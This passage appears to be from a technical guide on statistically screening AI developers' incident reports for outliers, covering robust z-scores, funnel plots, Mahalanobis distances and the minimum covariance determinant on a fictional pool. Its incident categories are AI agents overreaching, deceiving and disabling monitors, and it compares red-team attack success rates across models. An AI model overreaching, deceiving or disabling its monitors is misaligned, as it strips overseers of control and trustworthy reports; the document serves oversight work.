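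GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both columns, and its rate is about a third higher in the second. The sets of attacks differ, and the safeguards may have differed too. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% from one card with Astra's 8.5% from the other would overstate the gap if the second set is harder for every model. Scaling Astra's rate by the ratio of Sol's two rates (20.0/27.0) gives about 6%, but this assumes that the harder set raises both models' rates in proportion. Mixing numbers of attempts would be worse, because Sol's 3.1% for a single attempt looks better than Sonnet 5's 5.9% for 15 attempts, even though Sol is more than three times as vulnerable when both face 15.

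Attack success rates depend on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a constrained coding environment, but 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

Using a single tester avoids most of these problems. Gray Swan now publishes its own results for many developers' models in a public tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the share compromised within 15 attacks ranges from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open Nvidia model. Differences in the number of attempts cannot explain a gap that wide.

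### The z-score and its ceiling

Once the rates are comparable, the simplest screen for an extreme one is the z-score, which is a developer's distance from the mean in standard deviations:

*z* = (developer's rate − mean rate) / standard deviation of the rates.

The eight overreach rates in the fictional pool have a mean of 178.1 per million and a standard deviation of 171.3. H's z-score is (600 − 178.1) / 171.3 = 2.46. Analysts often flag values more than three standard deviations from the mean, and by that rule H is not an outlier.

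The rule could not have flagged H whatever it had reported. If H had reported 6,000 cases, its z-score would have been 2.47. The reason is that an extreme value raises the standard deviation as well as its own distance from the mean. Suppose one of *n* developers lies a distance *d* above the mean. The other developers' deviations must then add up to −*d*, and their squares add up to at least *d*²/(*n* − 1), which happens when the others are all equal. The variance is the total of all the squares divided by *n* − 1, so it is at least *d*²*n*/(*n* − 1)². Dividing *d* by the square root of this gives

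largest possible *z* = (*n* − 1)/√*n*.

In a pool of eight developers, none can be more than 7/√8 = 2.47 standard deviations from the mean. The limit is 2.85 for ten developers and 3.02 for eleven, so a three-standard-deviation rule can't flag anyone in a pool of fewer than eleven. (Some software divides by *n* to calculate the variance, which raises the limit for eight developers to 2.65.) Few pools of frontier developers are likely to have eleven members, and METR's had four, for which the limit is 1.5. Reporting that no developer in such a small pool exceeded three standard deviations therefore gives no information about the developers.

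Lowering the threshold to 2 would flag H, but a second extreme developer could still inflate the standard deviation enough that neither would be flagged.

### The robust z-score

The robust z-score uses a centre and a spread that one extreme value can hardly move. The centre is the median. The spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the developers' distances from that centre:

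robust *z* = (developer's rate − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

The median overreach rate is 125. The eight distances from it, in order, are 5, 5, 10, 15, 15, 25, 35 and 475, so the MAD is 15. H's robust z-score is 475 / (1.4826 × 15), or about 21, far above the usual cut-off of 3.5. The next most extreme developer is C, at −1.6. If H had reported 6,000 cases, the median and the MAD would have stayed the same, but H's score would have risen to about 264.

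The exact size of such a score means little. With eight developers, the MAD depends on the two middle distances, so small changes to ordinary developers' figures can change it considerably. Incident rates also tend to be skewed, with a few high values and none below zero, so some analysts take logarithms first. This lowers H's robust z-score to about 9, but H is still clearly different.

The method fails when more than half of the developers report the same number. Seven of the eight reported no disabled monitors, so the median and the MAD for that column are both zero, and computing H's score would require dividing by zero. Rare failures usually produce columns like this one. No z-score will help with such reports, so an analyst should read them individually.

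### Funnel plots

Both kinds of z-score treat every developer's rate as equally precise. In practice a developer with 10,000 runs can have a very high or low rate by luck, while one with ten million cannot. A funnel plot allows for this by plotting each developer's rate against its exposure, with limits that are wide where exposure is small and narrow where it is large. If incidents occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The three-standard-deviation limits are then

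θ ± 3√(θ/*m*),

where θ is the central rate per million runs and *m* is the developer's exposure in millions of runs. With a central rate of 125, the limits are:

| Agent runs | Lower limit per million | Upper limit per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 460 |
| 100,000 | 19 | 231 |
| 1,000,000 | 91 | 159 |
| 10,000,000 | 114 | 136 |

A rate of 300 per million would be within the limits for a developer with 10,000 runs, where it amounts to three incidents, but well outside them for a developer with a million. The formula is only approximate for small counts. At 10,000 runs the central rate implies 1.25 incidents, and a developer would exceed the upper limit by chance about 0.9% of the time instead of the intended 0.1%, so exact Poisson limits are better for counts this small.

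H had a million runs and lies far above its limit of 159. If the limits were centred on the pooled rate of 178 instead of the median, those for a million runs would be 138 and 218. H would still be outside its limits, but six of the seven ordinary developers would fall below theirs because H raises the pooled rate, an effect statisticians call swamping.

For red-team data, the exposure is usually the number of separate scenarios, not the number of attempts. The coding test of Claude Opus 5 included 8,000 attempts but only 40 scenarios, so the share of scenarios with at least one success, 32.5%, has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

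### Over-dispersion

Even with the median as the centre, C's rate of 90 falls just below the lower limit of 91, although nothing else about C looks odd. The limits allow only for chance, but developers also differ in their agents, customers and monitoring, and one fault can cause a cluster of incidents. Variation beyond what chance would produce is called over-dispersion. It is present even among the seven ordinary developers. If they all had the same true rate, there would be less than a 1% chance of their reported rates varying this much.

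The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed an adjustment for comparisons of hospitals, which have the same problem. The analyst measures each developer's distance from the centre in units of chance variation, squares the distances and averages the squares to get φ. If developers differed only by chance, φ would be about 1. If it is clearly larger, the analyst multiplies the width of the limits by √φ.

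One more step is necessary because H, at 42 units from the centre, is enough on its own to raise φ to 228 and make the limits 15 times as wide. The upper limit for a million runs becomes 632, and H is no longer outside it. Spiegelhalter therefore Winsorised the distances before averaging them, replacing the most extreme values with the nearest less extreme ones. He typically replaced 10% of the values at each end, which for eight developers is roughly one at each end. H's distance of 42 then becomes D's 1.3, and C's −3.1 becomes A's −2.2. This gives a φ of 2.1 and limits of 77 and 173, which put C inside and leave H far outside. Winsorising can also limit a developer's influence on a pooled rate.

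Multiplying the limits suits some pools better than others. For a developer with 100 million runs, the adjusted limits would still be only about five per million either side of the centre, so a trivial difference could trigger a flag. An alternative is to add the between-developer variance, written τ², to the chance variance:

θ ± 3√(θ/*m* + τ²).

If true rates vary between developers with a standard deviation τ of 13 per million, the limits for that developer would be about 86 and 164, and further runs would hardly narrow them. For a developer with one million runs they would be about 74 and 176. Allowing for this variation is usually more sensible when exposures differ greatly, but τ is very hard to estimate from a handful of developers.

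Both versions treat the existing variation among developers as normal. If most developers differ because their monitoring is poor, wider limits will make poor monitoring harder to detect. A regulator might reasonably look at both sets of limits and ask why ordinary developers cross the narrower set.

A flag from any of these methods shows that a developer differs from the others, not that its data are wrong. It is a good reason to read H's reports first, but it does not by itself justify deleting them. The same is true for developers below the lower limit.

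## Finding outliers across several measures at once

Tests on one measure at a time easily flag H but don't flag G. G reported 135 cases of overreach, between F's 130 and D's 140, and 190 cases of deception, the same as C. Its robust z-scores are 0.4 and −0.8, far inside the usual limit of 3.5.

G's two figures look odd only in combination. Among developers A to F, those with more overreach reports also have more deception reports, and each has between 1.9 and 2.1 deception reports for every overreach report. On that pattern, G's 135 overreach reports would correspond to about 259 deception reports, but G has 69 fewer.

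A broken pattern can give a clue to the cause. If G's monitors caught fewer incidents of every kind, both figures would fall in roughly the same proportion and the ratio would stay near two. G may miss deception in particular, its agents may actually deceive less, or it may classify events differently. Moving 28 of its reports from overreach to deception would give it 107 and 218, which fits the pattern almost exactly.

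Measurement laboratories produce outliers of this kind too. Ellison (2018), in *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data*, examined potassium results from 25 laboratories that had each tested the same two water samples. Lab29 looked normal on plots of one sample at a time but lay far from the others on a plot of one sample against the other, almost certainly because it had mixed up the sample labels.

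### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a developer lies from the centre of the data, in units that allow for the spread of each measure and the correlation between measures. Its square is

*D*² = (*x* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*).

Here *x* is the developer's list of figures (135 and 190 for G), *m* is the list of means, and *x* − *m* is the list of deviations from the centre. *S* is the covariance matrix, a square table with each measure's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of measures elsewhere. A covariance is positive when two measures tend to be high together. *S*⁻¹ is the inverse of *S*, and multiplying by it is the matrix equivalent of dividing by a variance. The ᵀ turns the column of deviations into a row, so the product is a single number.

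With one measure, *D*² is just the square of the z-score. With two, it depends on the two z-scores and their correlation *r*:

*D*² = (*z*₁² + *z*₂² − 2*r* *z*₁*z*₂) / (1 − *r*²).

If the measures are uncorrelated, *D*² is the sum of the squared z-scores. If they are strongly positively correlated, deviations in the same direction largely cancel out, while deviations in opposite directions count heavily. Across A to F, the correlation between overreach and deception is 0.96. Relative to them, G's z-scores are 1.07 for overreach and −1.41 for deception, which gives a *D*² of about 73. If G's z-score for deception had been +1.41, *D*² would have been only 2.9.

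Analysts usually compare *D*² with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of measures. *D*² follows this distribution if the data are normal and the true mean and covariance are known. The usual cut-off is the 97.5th percentile, which is 7.38 for two measures and 20.5 for ten. Even when these conditions hold, a pool of eight ordinary developers would produce at least one false flag about 18% of the time.

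### Masking and swamping

In practice the analyst has to estimate the mean and covariance from the same data that may contain the outliers. The table gives *D*² for each developer when the estimates come from all eight developers, from everyone except H, and from A to F only.

| Developer | All eight | A to G | A to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.02 | 2.33 |
| C | 1.76 | 2.37 | 1.98 |
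| D | 2.82 | 2.48 | 1.98 |
| E | 0.32 | 0.68 | 2.33 |
| F | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| G | 1.48 | 4.76 | 72.6 |
| H | 6.08 | 981 | 8,571 |

With all eight developers in the calculation, the test flags none of them. H scores only 6.08, and D, which fits the pattern well, scores higher than G. Including H raises the mean overreach count from 115 to 178 and the standard deviation from 19 to 171, and changes the correlation from 0.96 to −0.12. Without the strong correlation, G's departure from the pattern no longer stands out. This is masking, in which an outlier goes undetected because it, or another outlier, has distorted the mean and spread.

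Lowering the cut-off would not help, because the second developer flagged would be D and the third would be C. This is the same swamping that occurs in the funnel plot centred on the pooled rate.

Removing the most extreme developer and running the test again does not solve the problem either. Without H, G has the highest score of the seven, but at 4.76 it is still below the cut-off. G masks itself, because its own figures reduce the correlation to 0.55. (A pool this small also limits how high any score can go.)

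When the estimates come from A to F alone, both outliers are obvious. But these scores overstate the evidence, because the analyst chose A to F after seeing the data. If the six developers that fit together best are used for the estimates, the remaining two will look far away, so this test flags developers too easily. Six developers also give only a rough estimate of the covariance. Even if the analyst had chosen A to F in advance, the right cut-off for judging another developer would be about 31 rather than 7.38. G exceeds 31 too, but that cut-off is still too low when the six were picked because their results were close together.

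Ellison's real laboratory data show the same effects. The ordinary correlation between the two potassium results was 0.04, while four robust estimates ranged from 0.67 to 0.86. In a second comparison of eight elements in one water sample, ordinary Mahalanobis distances flagged no laboratory, even at the 95% level. Robust distances put at least four laboratories above the 99% level. One of these reported a very high value for arsenic, and another reported outlying values for cadmium and lead and reported no nickel.

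Outliers can also create a correlation that the rest of the data lack. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) gives an example from a set of 59 Italian wines. The ordinary correlation between malic acid and the amino acid proline is −0.37, but the robust correlation is 0.10, because a few unusual wines produced the apparent trend.

### The minimum covariance determinant

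The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, replaces the analyst's choice of a central group with a rule. The determinant of a covariance matrix is a single number for the overall spread of the data. For two measures it equals the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. It is small when the points lie close together or close to a line. The MCD looks for the subset with the smallest determinant, as follows:

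1. Choose the subset size *h*, which must be at least half the number of developers. With *n* developers and *p* measures, common choices are (*n* + *p* + 1)/2, rounded down, and 0.75*n*. These give five and six for the fictional pool.
2. Take a starting subset and calculate its mean and covariance. Measure every developer's distance from that centre, including those outside the subset, and keep the *h* nearest as the new subset. This is a concentration step, and it never increases the determinant. Repeat it until the subset stops changing.
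3. Do the same from many other starting subsets, and keep the result with the smallest determinant.
4. Multiply the covariance by a consistency factor. The tightest part of a data set has less spread than the whole, so without this correction the estimate would be too small. The factor is 1.86 for two measures when *h* is 75% of the pool.
5. Calculate each developer's distance with the corrected estimates. Give weight one to everyone below the cut-off and weight zero to the rest, then recalculate the mean and covariance from those with weight one. This is called reweighting.
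6. Use the reweighted estimates to calculate the final distances, known as robust distances.

In the fictional pool, suppose *h* is six and the first subset is A, B, C, D, E and G, with a determinant of about 267,000. G's squared distance from the subset's centre is 3.9 and F's is 1.0, so the first concentration step replaces G with F, and the determinant falls to 23,400. The next step leaves the subset A to F unchanged, so the search from this start ends. After the consistency correction, G's squared distance is 39 and H's is about 4,610, so both get weight zero. Reweighting without a further correction then gives the scores in the last column of the table, 73 for G and 8,571 for H.

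Starting from A, B, C, E, F and G gives the wrong result. A concentration step leaves this subset unchanged, with a determinant of about 163,000, because G (3.9) is nearer to its centre than D is (5.5). An analyst who tried only this start would conclude that G was ordinary. To reduce this risk, FastMCD, the standard algorithm, starts from many small random subsets, so two runs can give different answers. Eight developers form only 28 subsets of six, so a computer can check them all. The subset A to F has the smallest determinant by a factor of about seven.

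A larger *h* uses more of the good data but may include outliers and bring back masking. If there are no outliers and *h* is half of a large data set, the MCD's variance estimates for two measures are only 6% efficient, meaning that the ordinary method would be as precise with 6% of the data. According to Hubert and colleagues' review, raising *h* to 75% increases this to 26%, while starting at half and then reweighting increases it to about 46%. Some software uses half by default and some uses 75%, so an analyst should report the setting.

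Reweighting reduces the effect of *h* but does not remove it. Li and Jin (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, applied the MCD to six measurements on each of 100 counterfeit banknotes. Starting with subsets of *h* = 53 and *h* = 75 notes, they kept 79 and 82 notes after reweighting. Their own method, which enlarges the subset until the nearest note outside it stops getting further away, chose a subset of 85 notes and kept all 85 after reweighting. Nobody knows which notes are true outliers, so the comparison does not show which result is best.

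In the fictional pool, the choice of *h* happens to matter little. Two subsets of five tie for the smallest determinant. Both leave out G and H, but one also leaves out B and the other E. G's squared distance before correction is 141 with the subset that omits B and 122 with the one that omits E, compared with 73 for a subset of six. Reweighting brings back whichever of B or E was left out, and the final estimates are the same for all three subsets.

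The MCD has other weaknesses. Hubert and colleagues point out that the chi-square cut-off often flags too many observations. They also recommend at least five observations per measure, so eight developers are too few even for two measures. Ellison found that some software underestimated the spread when there were fewer than about 60 data points, which would also produce too many flags. For laboratory comparisons, Ellison preferred an estimator called OGK, which builds the covariance matrix from pairs of measures and can handle more measures with the same number of laboratories.

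Rare failures can make the distances impossible to calculate. If the analyst adds disabled-monitor reports as a third measure, any subset without H has no variance on that measure, because A to G all have zero. The subset's covariance matrix then has a determinant of zero and therefore no inverse, which the distance calculation needs. As with the robust z-score, rare counts have to stay out of the calculation.

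### Many measures or many records

A pool with ten measures would require estimating 55 variances and covariances, far more than data from a few developers can support. Principal component analysis replaces the measures with a smaller number of weighted combinations, called components. The first component is the combination along which the data vary most, the second is the one that varies most among those at right angles to the first, and so on. A few components often describe most of the variation.

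Ordinary principal component analysis has the same weakness as the ordinary covariance, because an outlier can pull the first component towards itself. *ROBPCA* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Vanden Branden, 2005) proposed a robust version. The method first expresses the data in fewer than *n* dimensions, where *n* is the number of observations, without losing any information. It then finds a small number of components that fit the bulk of the data and uses ideas from the MCD to estimate the centre and spread along them. Each observation gets two distances. The score distance measures how far out it lies along the components, and the orthogonal distance measures how far it lies from the line or plane that the components form.

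For A to F, one component captures 98% of the variation in overreach and deception. It runs along the line on which both rise together. G's score distance is 0.7, well below the cut-off of 2.2, so its overall level is ordinary. Its orthogonal distance is 38 reports, while none of A to F is more than 7 from the line, so its mix is unusual. H is unusual in both level and mix, with a score distance of 7.3 and an orthogonal distance of 418.

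Robust principal component analysis can find outliers even when there are far more measures than observations. One test used the light absorbed by 39 petrol samples at 226 wavelengths. Six of the samples contained added alcohol. Ordinary principal component analysis detected only one of the six, and barely, while the robust version clearly detected them all.

Another example in the same paper shows that a change in measurement can produce a group of outliers. In a set of 180 glass samples, the method separated a large group of measurements from the rest. Somebody had cleaned the detector's window before the last 38 measurements, so more radiation reached the detector. Similarly, if three of eight developers installed a better monitor, they might look like a group of outliers.

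The usual advice for robust principal components is to have more than five developers for each component, so eight developers allow only one. The analyst must also choose how many components to keep and whether to rescale the measures first, since a measure with large numbers will otherwise dominate. A rare failure contributes little to the overall variation, so the main components probably won't reflect it.

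Isolation forests and the local outlier factor are popular alternatives from machine learning. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from everything else. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the area around a point is with the areas around its neighbours. Neither method assumes that the data form a single oval cloud. *Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Audit Analytics* (2025), a case study of US government spending data, describes a simpler related method that uses only the distance from a point to its nearest neighbours.

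These methods suit thousands of records better than eight developers. Common software for the local outlier factor uses 20 neighbours by default, but each developer in this pool has only seven. These methods could be more useful for screening individual reports, for example to choose which of the pool's 1,425 overreach reports a reviewer should read first.

### Shares of incident types

Some pools, perhaps including California's, will contain only incident counts. An analyst can still compare the mix of incident types, because dividing the count for each type by the developer's total cancels out the number of runs. It also cancels out any difference in detection or reporting that affects every type equally.

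Shares cannot go straight into a Mahalanobis distance. They always add up to 100%, so a rise in one forces a fall in others, and the covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual solution is to analyse the logarithms of ratios instead. If a developer's shares are *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the centred log-ratio of type *j* is

clr*ⱼ* = ln(*x*ⱼ / *g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the shares, the *k*th root of their product. These values always add up to zero, so their covariance matrix still has no inverse. A further transformation, the isometric log-ratio, turns the *k* values into *k* − 1 coordinates without changing the distances between developers. The MCD works on those coordinates.

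With two types there is only one coordinate, which is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. For overreach and deception, H's robust z-score on this coordinate is −12.9 and G's is −2.4. A cut-off of 3.5 would flag H but not G, because G's deviation is too small relative to the spread among the ordinary ratios. The method also ignores the total, so it would not flag a developer with ten times as many reports as everyone else but in the usual proportions.

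Zeros are a serious problem because zero has no logarithm. *Anomaly Detection for Compositional Data using VSI MEWMA control chart* (2022) requires every part of a composition to be strictly positive, and seven of the eight developers have no disabled-monitor reports. Analysts can replace each zero with a small number, but their choice of number largely determines the result. H's three reports are six times everyone else's count if the replacement is half a report, and 60 times if it is a twentieth. Merging disabled monitors into a wider category would avoid the zeros, but it would also hide H's three reports.

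*Log-Ratio Propagation on the Simplex* (Templ, 2026) explains that one wrong figure also affects all the centred log-ratios. Multiplying one of *k* parts by a factor δ raises that part's log-ratio by (1 − 1/*k*) ln δ and lowers each of the others by (1/*k*) ln δ. If a developer reports one of four incident types at ten times its true number, that type's log-ratio rises by 1.73 and the other three fall by 0.58 each, so all four look wrong.

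An analyst can often find the bad figure by comparing the types in pairs, because the error changes only the ratios that include it. Templ shows that standard methods for finding single bad figures can flag the wrong one when applied to log-ratios, although their estimates are still useful in practice.

### Flagging one figure instead of the whole developer

The MCD and robust principal components flag whole developers. If they flag H and the analyst removes it, the pool loses H's ordinary deception figure as well as its extreme overreach figure. Cellwise methods flag individual figures, so they could flag only H's 600 for overreach. The rest of H's data would stay in the pool, and the deception rate would still draw on all eight developers.

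*Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) reviews these methods. One of the best known, Detect Deviating Cells, uses robust regressions to predict each figure from the other measures and flags figures far from their predictions. In a data set of 297 cars, for example, it flagged the width of the Fiat 500 Abarth. Other cars were just as narrow, but cars with its speed and acceleration were wider.

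The case for judging figures individually gets stronger as the number of measures grows. If each figure has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a developer that reports 14 measures has a 51% chance of at least one error. With 70 measures, the chance is 97%. Removing every developer with a wrong figure would then leave almost no developers in the pool. The MCD would also fail, because it needs at least half of the developers to have no errors.

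The approach cannot show which of G's two counts is wrong. G has 69 fewer deception reports than expected from its overreach count, but 45 more overreach reports than expected from its deception count. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2023) describes the same problem and concludes that two measures are not enough to identify the outlying figure. A third measure correlated with both might be enough. If G also had unusually few reports of agents trying to delete logs for its overreach count, but a normal number for its deception count, the overreach count would be more likely to be wrong.

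The MCD also has a cellwise version, cellMCD, described in *The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2022). It looks for the centre, the covariance and the set of trusted figures that together fit the data best, with a penalty for each figure it leaves out, because otherwise it would leave out too many. It must keep at least 75% of the figures for each measure and needs at least five cases per measure, so it suits a pool of eight no better than the ordinary MCD does. For larger pools, *RobPy* (Leyder, Raymaekers and colleagues, 2024) provides both versions in Python, along with robust principal components and Detect Deviating Cells.

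Some cellwise methods also replace a flagged figure with a predicted one. For H, the prediction based on its deception count and the pattern of A to F is about 102 overreach reports instead of 600. This substitution is reasonable for estimating how overreach and deception are related at a typical developer. But if H's reports are genuine, it would remove nearly 500 real incidents from any estimate of how often agents overreach.

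## What these tests can show with few developers

H's squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all eight developers was 6.08, below the usual cut-off of 7.38. Masking lowered the score, but with eight developers no score can exceed 6.125, so the test could not have flagged any developer, whatever they reported.

### The ceiling on the distance

When the mean and covariance come from the same *n* developers that the analyst is testing,

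largest possible *D*² = (*n* − 1)²/*n*.

The limit on z-scores also limits the squared Mahalanobis distance, *D*². An analyst could combine several measures into one by giving each a weight, for example overreach reports minus half the deception reports, and then calculate each developer's z-score on the combination. A developer's *D*² equals the largest squared z-score that any choice of weights can give it. With *n* developers, no z-score can exceed (*n* − 1)/√*n*, so *D*² cannot exceed (*n* − 1)²/*n*, however many measures there are.

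The limit for one measure is called Samuelson's inequality. *A multivariate version of Samuelson's inequality* (Trenkler and Puntanen, 2005) extends it to several measures. *Bounds for the largest Mahalanobis distance* (2006) derives upper and lower limits for the highest score in a data set and shows that real data can reach them.

The ceiling depends only on the number of developers, while the chi-square cut-off rises with the number of measures. Wider comparisons therefore need larger pools before a flag is even possible:

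| Measures | Chi-square cut-off (97.5%) | Smallest pool in which a flag is possible | Ceiling at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.38 | 10 | 8.10 |
| 3 | 9.35 | 12 | 10.08 |
| 5 | 12.83 | 15 | 13.07 |
| 10 | 20.48 | 23 | 21.04 |

This test is nearly useless even with a pool of the minimum size. With ten developers and two measures, an outlier's squared distance from the other nine would have to be about 91 before its score in the full pool passed 7.38.

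Adding measures also makes the developers harder to tell apart. With *p* measures, the developers' scores always add up to *p*(*n* − 1), which is 14 for the fictional pool. With *n* − 1 measures, the total is (*n* − 1)², which is *n* times the ceiling, so every developer must score the maximum. Eight developers compared on seven measures would each score 6.125, even if one had reported a thousand times as many incidents as the rest. With eight measures, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the scores can't be calculated.

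### A cut-off that fits the pool

The chi-square cut-off is for a known mean and covariance, and here the analyst has to estimate both. Penny (1996), in *Appropriate Critical Values When Testing for a Single Multivariate Outlier*, gives the correct value for a single outlier in normally distributed data:

cut-off = *p*(*n* − 1)²*F* / [*n*(*n* − *p* − 1 + *pF*)],

where *F* is the chosen percentile of the F distribution, a standard curve for ratios of variances, with *p* and *n* − *p* − 1 degrees of freedom. For eight developers, two measures and the 97.5th percentile, the cut-off is 4.72. H's 6.08 is well above it, and also above the 5.5 that results from allowing for eight tests. So an ordinary Mahalanobis distance can identify H after all, provided that the analyst does not use the cut-off that most textbooks and software suggest.

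The choice of formula matters a lot in small samples. For Penny's example of a clinical data set with ten patients and five variables, an older recommended formula, which Penny rejects, gives a cut-off of about 45 at the 95% level, but no patient could score more than 8.1. The correct cut-off is about 7.2.

G is a more borderline case. It scores only 1.48 with H in the pool. Without H, it scores 4.76, above the corrected cut-off of 4.33, so the test flags it. But an analyst who allows for having tested seven developers would raise the cut-off to 4.84, and the test would no longer flag G.

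Penny's cut-off is for a single outlier and can miss a pair. If two of eight developers report identical figures, neither can score more than 2.63, however far they are from the other six. If a second developer reported the same figures as H, the test would therefore flag neither.

### Why robust distances do not solve the problem

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) avoids the ceiling by leaving suspected outliers out of the estimates, which is how H could score 8,571. The estimates then depend entirely on the remaining developers' data. Hardin and Rocke note in their 1999 draft on robust distances that a usable covariance matrix needs at least one more point than there are measures, and an estimate from only that many points would be extremely unstable.

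Unstable estimates make ordinary developers look distant. Suppose A to F had been the reference group from the start, and a seventh developer joined whose true rates came from the same normal distribution. Its squared distance from the six would exceed 7.38 about 19% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. The MCD makes this worse because it uses the developers' results to select the most tightly grouped ones.

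Hardin and Rocke (2005), in *The Distribution of Robust Distances*, found the chi-square approximation poor even in quite large samples and proposed a cut-off based on the F distribution. They reasoned that extreme points almost never enter the MCD's central subset, so they behave much like new points not used in the estimates. To set the degrees of freedom, they worked out how many ordinary observations would give a covariance estimate as precise as the MCD's.

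Cerioli, Riani and Atkinson (2009), in *Controlling the size of multivariate outlier tests with the MCD estimator*, tested several such cut-offs on simulated normal data that contained no outliers. They generated 50,000 data sets for each combination of sample size and number of measures, and set the cut-offs so that only 1% of data sets should have had any flag. With 50 observations, the actual shares were:

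| Measures | MCD with chi-square cut-off | Reweighted MCD with chi-square cut-off | MCD with Hardin and Rocke's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.6% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 93.4% | 54.9% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 94.7% | 8.2% |

Hardin and Rocke's cut-off is clearly the best of the three, but with two measures it flagged only 0.1% of individual observations when the target was 1%, so it would miss some real outliers. Even with 500 observations, the MCD with the chi-square cut-off wrongly flagged at least one observation in 8.3% of data sets with two measures. Cerioli and colleagues calculated corrected cut-offs by simulation and consider them reliable unless the sample is much smaller than 50.

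In a later paper, *Multivariate Outlier Detection With High-Breakdown Estimators* (2010), Cerioli gives formulas that need no new simulation. They set one cut-off for observations that count towards the final estimates and a much higher one for those that reweighting leaves out. In tests on 5,000 clean data sets, each with 40 observations and five measures, the new rule wrongly flagged at least one observation in 1.7% of the sets, against a target of 1%. The reweighted MCD with a chi-square cut-off did so in 51.6%. In measurements of 100 genuine Swiss banknotes, the chi-square rules flagged some notes as outliers, while the new rule flagged none.

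For a developer outside a reference group of *m* others, Cerioli's cut-off is

[(*m* + 1)/*m*] × [(*m* − 1)*p*/(*m* − *p*)] × *F*,

where *F* has *p* and *m* − *p* degrees of freedom. With A to F as the reference group and two measures, this is the 31.1 that a new developer would have to exceed. Allowing for tests of all eight developers raises it to about 98. Cerioli's method also scales up the covariance slightly, which reduces G's score from 73 to 66 and H's from 8,571 to about 7,760. H exceeds both cut-offs, while G exceeds only the lower one.

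Cerioli proposes a compromise for such cases. The analyst first applies the strict cut-off and, if any developer exceeds it, tests all of them again with the lenient one. Under this rule, the analyst flags G because H is present. In simulations with 200 observations, five measures and 5% outliers, the rule wrongly flagged slightly under 1% of the ordinary observations. When there were no outliers, it flagged about 0.02%.

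None of this shows that the formulas work for eight developers. Cerioli's smallest samples had 40 observations, and Hardin and Rocke's cut-off may not exist for a very small pool. Green warns in the documentation for a software version of the cut-off that one of the degrees of freedom can be zero or negative, in which case the program returns no value.

### Testing many measures

Testing each measure separately avoids large covariance matrices, but every extra test adds another chance of a false flag. Eight developers and ten measures require 80 tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 55%. Correlation between the measures usually lowers that figure, but seldom by enough that the problem can be ignored.

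Testing measures in pairs makes the problem worse, because ten measures form 45 pairs and a search for another case like G would involve 360 tests. Cerioli and colleagues describe this problem in quality control for microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Other researchers had calculated several distances for each array from different sets of variables. Ignoring the number of tests makes a laboratory more likely to discard good arrays and the information in them.

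The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 1% across 80 tests, each test must use a rate of 0.0125%. This is valid even if the tests are correlated, but it makes moderate outliers very hard to detect. It also works only if the analyst counts every comparison made, including those that showed no outlier and were left out of the report.

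### Fewer measures or more rows

Choosing one or two measures before seeing the data is probably the most effective remedy. The table shows the squared distance one developer must be from seven others to exceed the 97.5% cut-off.

| Measures | Chi-square cut-off | Cut-off that allows for estimation from seven developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 51.3 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 138 |
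| 5 | 12.8 | 674 |
| 6 | 14.4 | about 38,600 |

At first, each added measure roughly doubles the required distance, and by the sixth measure the distance is too large for the test to be useful. But using only a few measures requires the analyst to know beforehand where trouble is likely to appear. For example, a regulator that had chosen only overreach would have missed G.

Splitting the data by month or by model creates more rows but may add little information, because rows from the same developer share its monitoring, definitions and customers. For example, if each of the eight developers reported monthly for a year, the analyst would have 96 rows. If each developer's monthly figures had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, those 96 rows would contain about as much information on the overall average as ten independent ones.

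The extra rows don't remove the ceiling in any useful way either. If all eight developers report for the same number of months, the squared distance of one developer's average from the overall mean stays below 7, however many months there are. A chi-square test with a cut-off of 7.38 would therefore still miss a developer that was extreme by the same amount every month.

Finer rows are more useful for finding which of a developer's models or months is unusual, but a test that treats these rows as independent will understate the uncertainty in comparisons between developers. The analyst can model variation between developers separately from variation within them, but has only eight developers from which to estimate the variation between them.

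### Predicting each developer from the others

In leave-one-out prediction, the analyst estimates the mean and covariance from all developers but one, then checks whether the omitted developer is where those estimates would place it. H's squared distance from the other seven is 981, far above the 23.1 in the table. For normal data, this test is equivalent to Penny's, so the two always agree.

The method assumes that the remaining developers are ordinary, so leaving out one developer at a time cannot undo masking by another. When G is left out, H is still among the seven used for the prediction, and G's squared distance is only about 2.2.

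A reference group fixed in advance avoids this if the group is sound. Suppose A to F had founded the pool, and its rules required the analyst to compare any later member with them. G and H would then both exceed the cut-off of 31.1 when they joined. Assuming normally distributed data and similar definitions and monitoring, an ordinary newcomer would be at least as far from the group as G only about 0.6% of the time.

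### Comparing a developer with its own past

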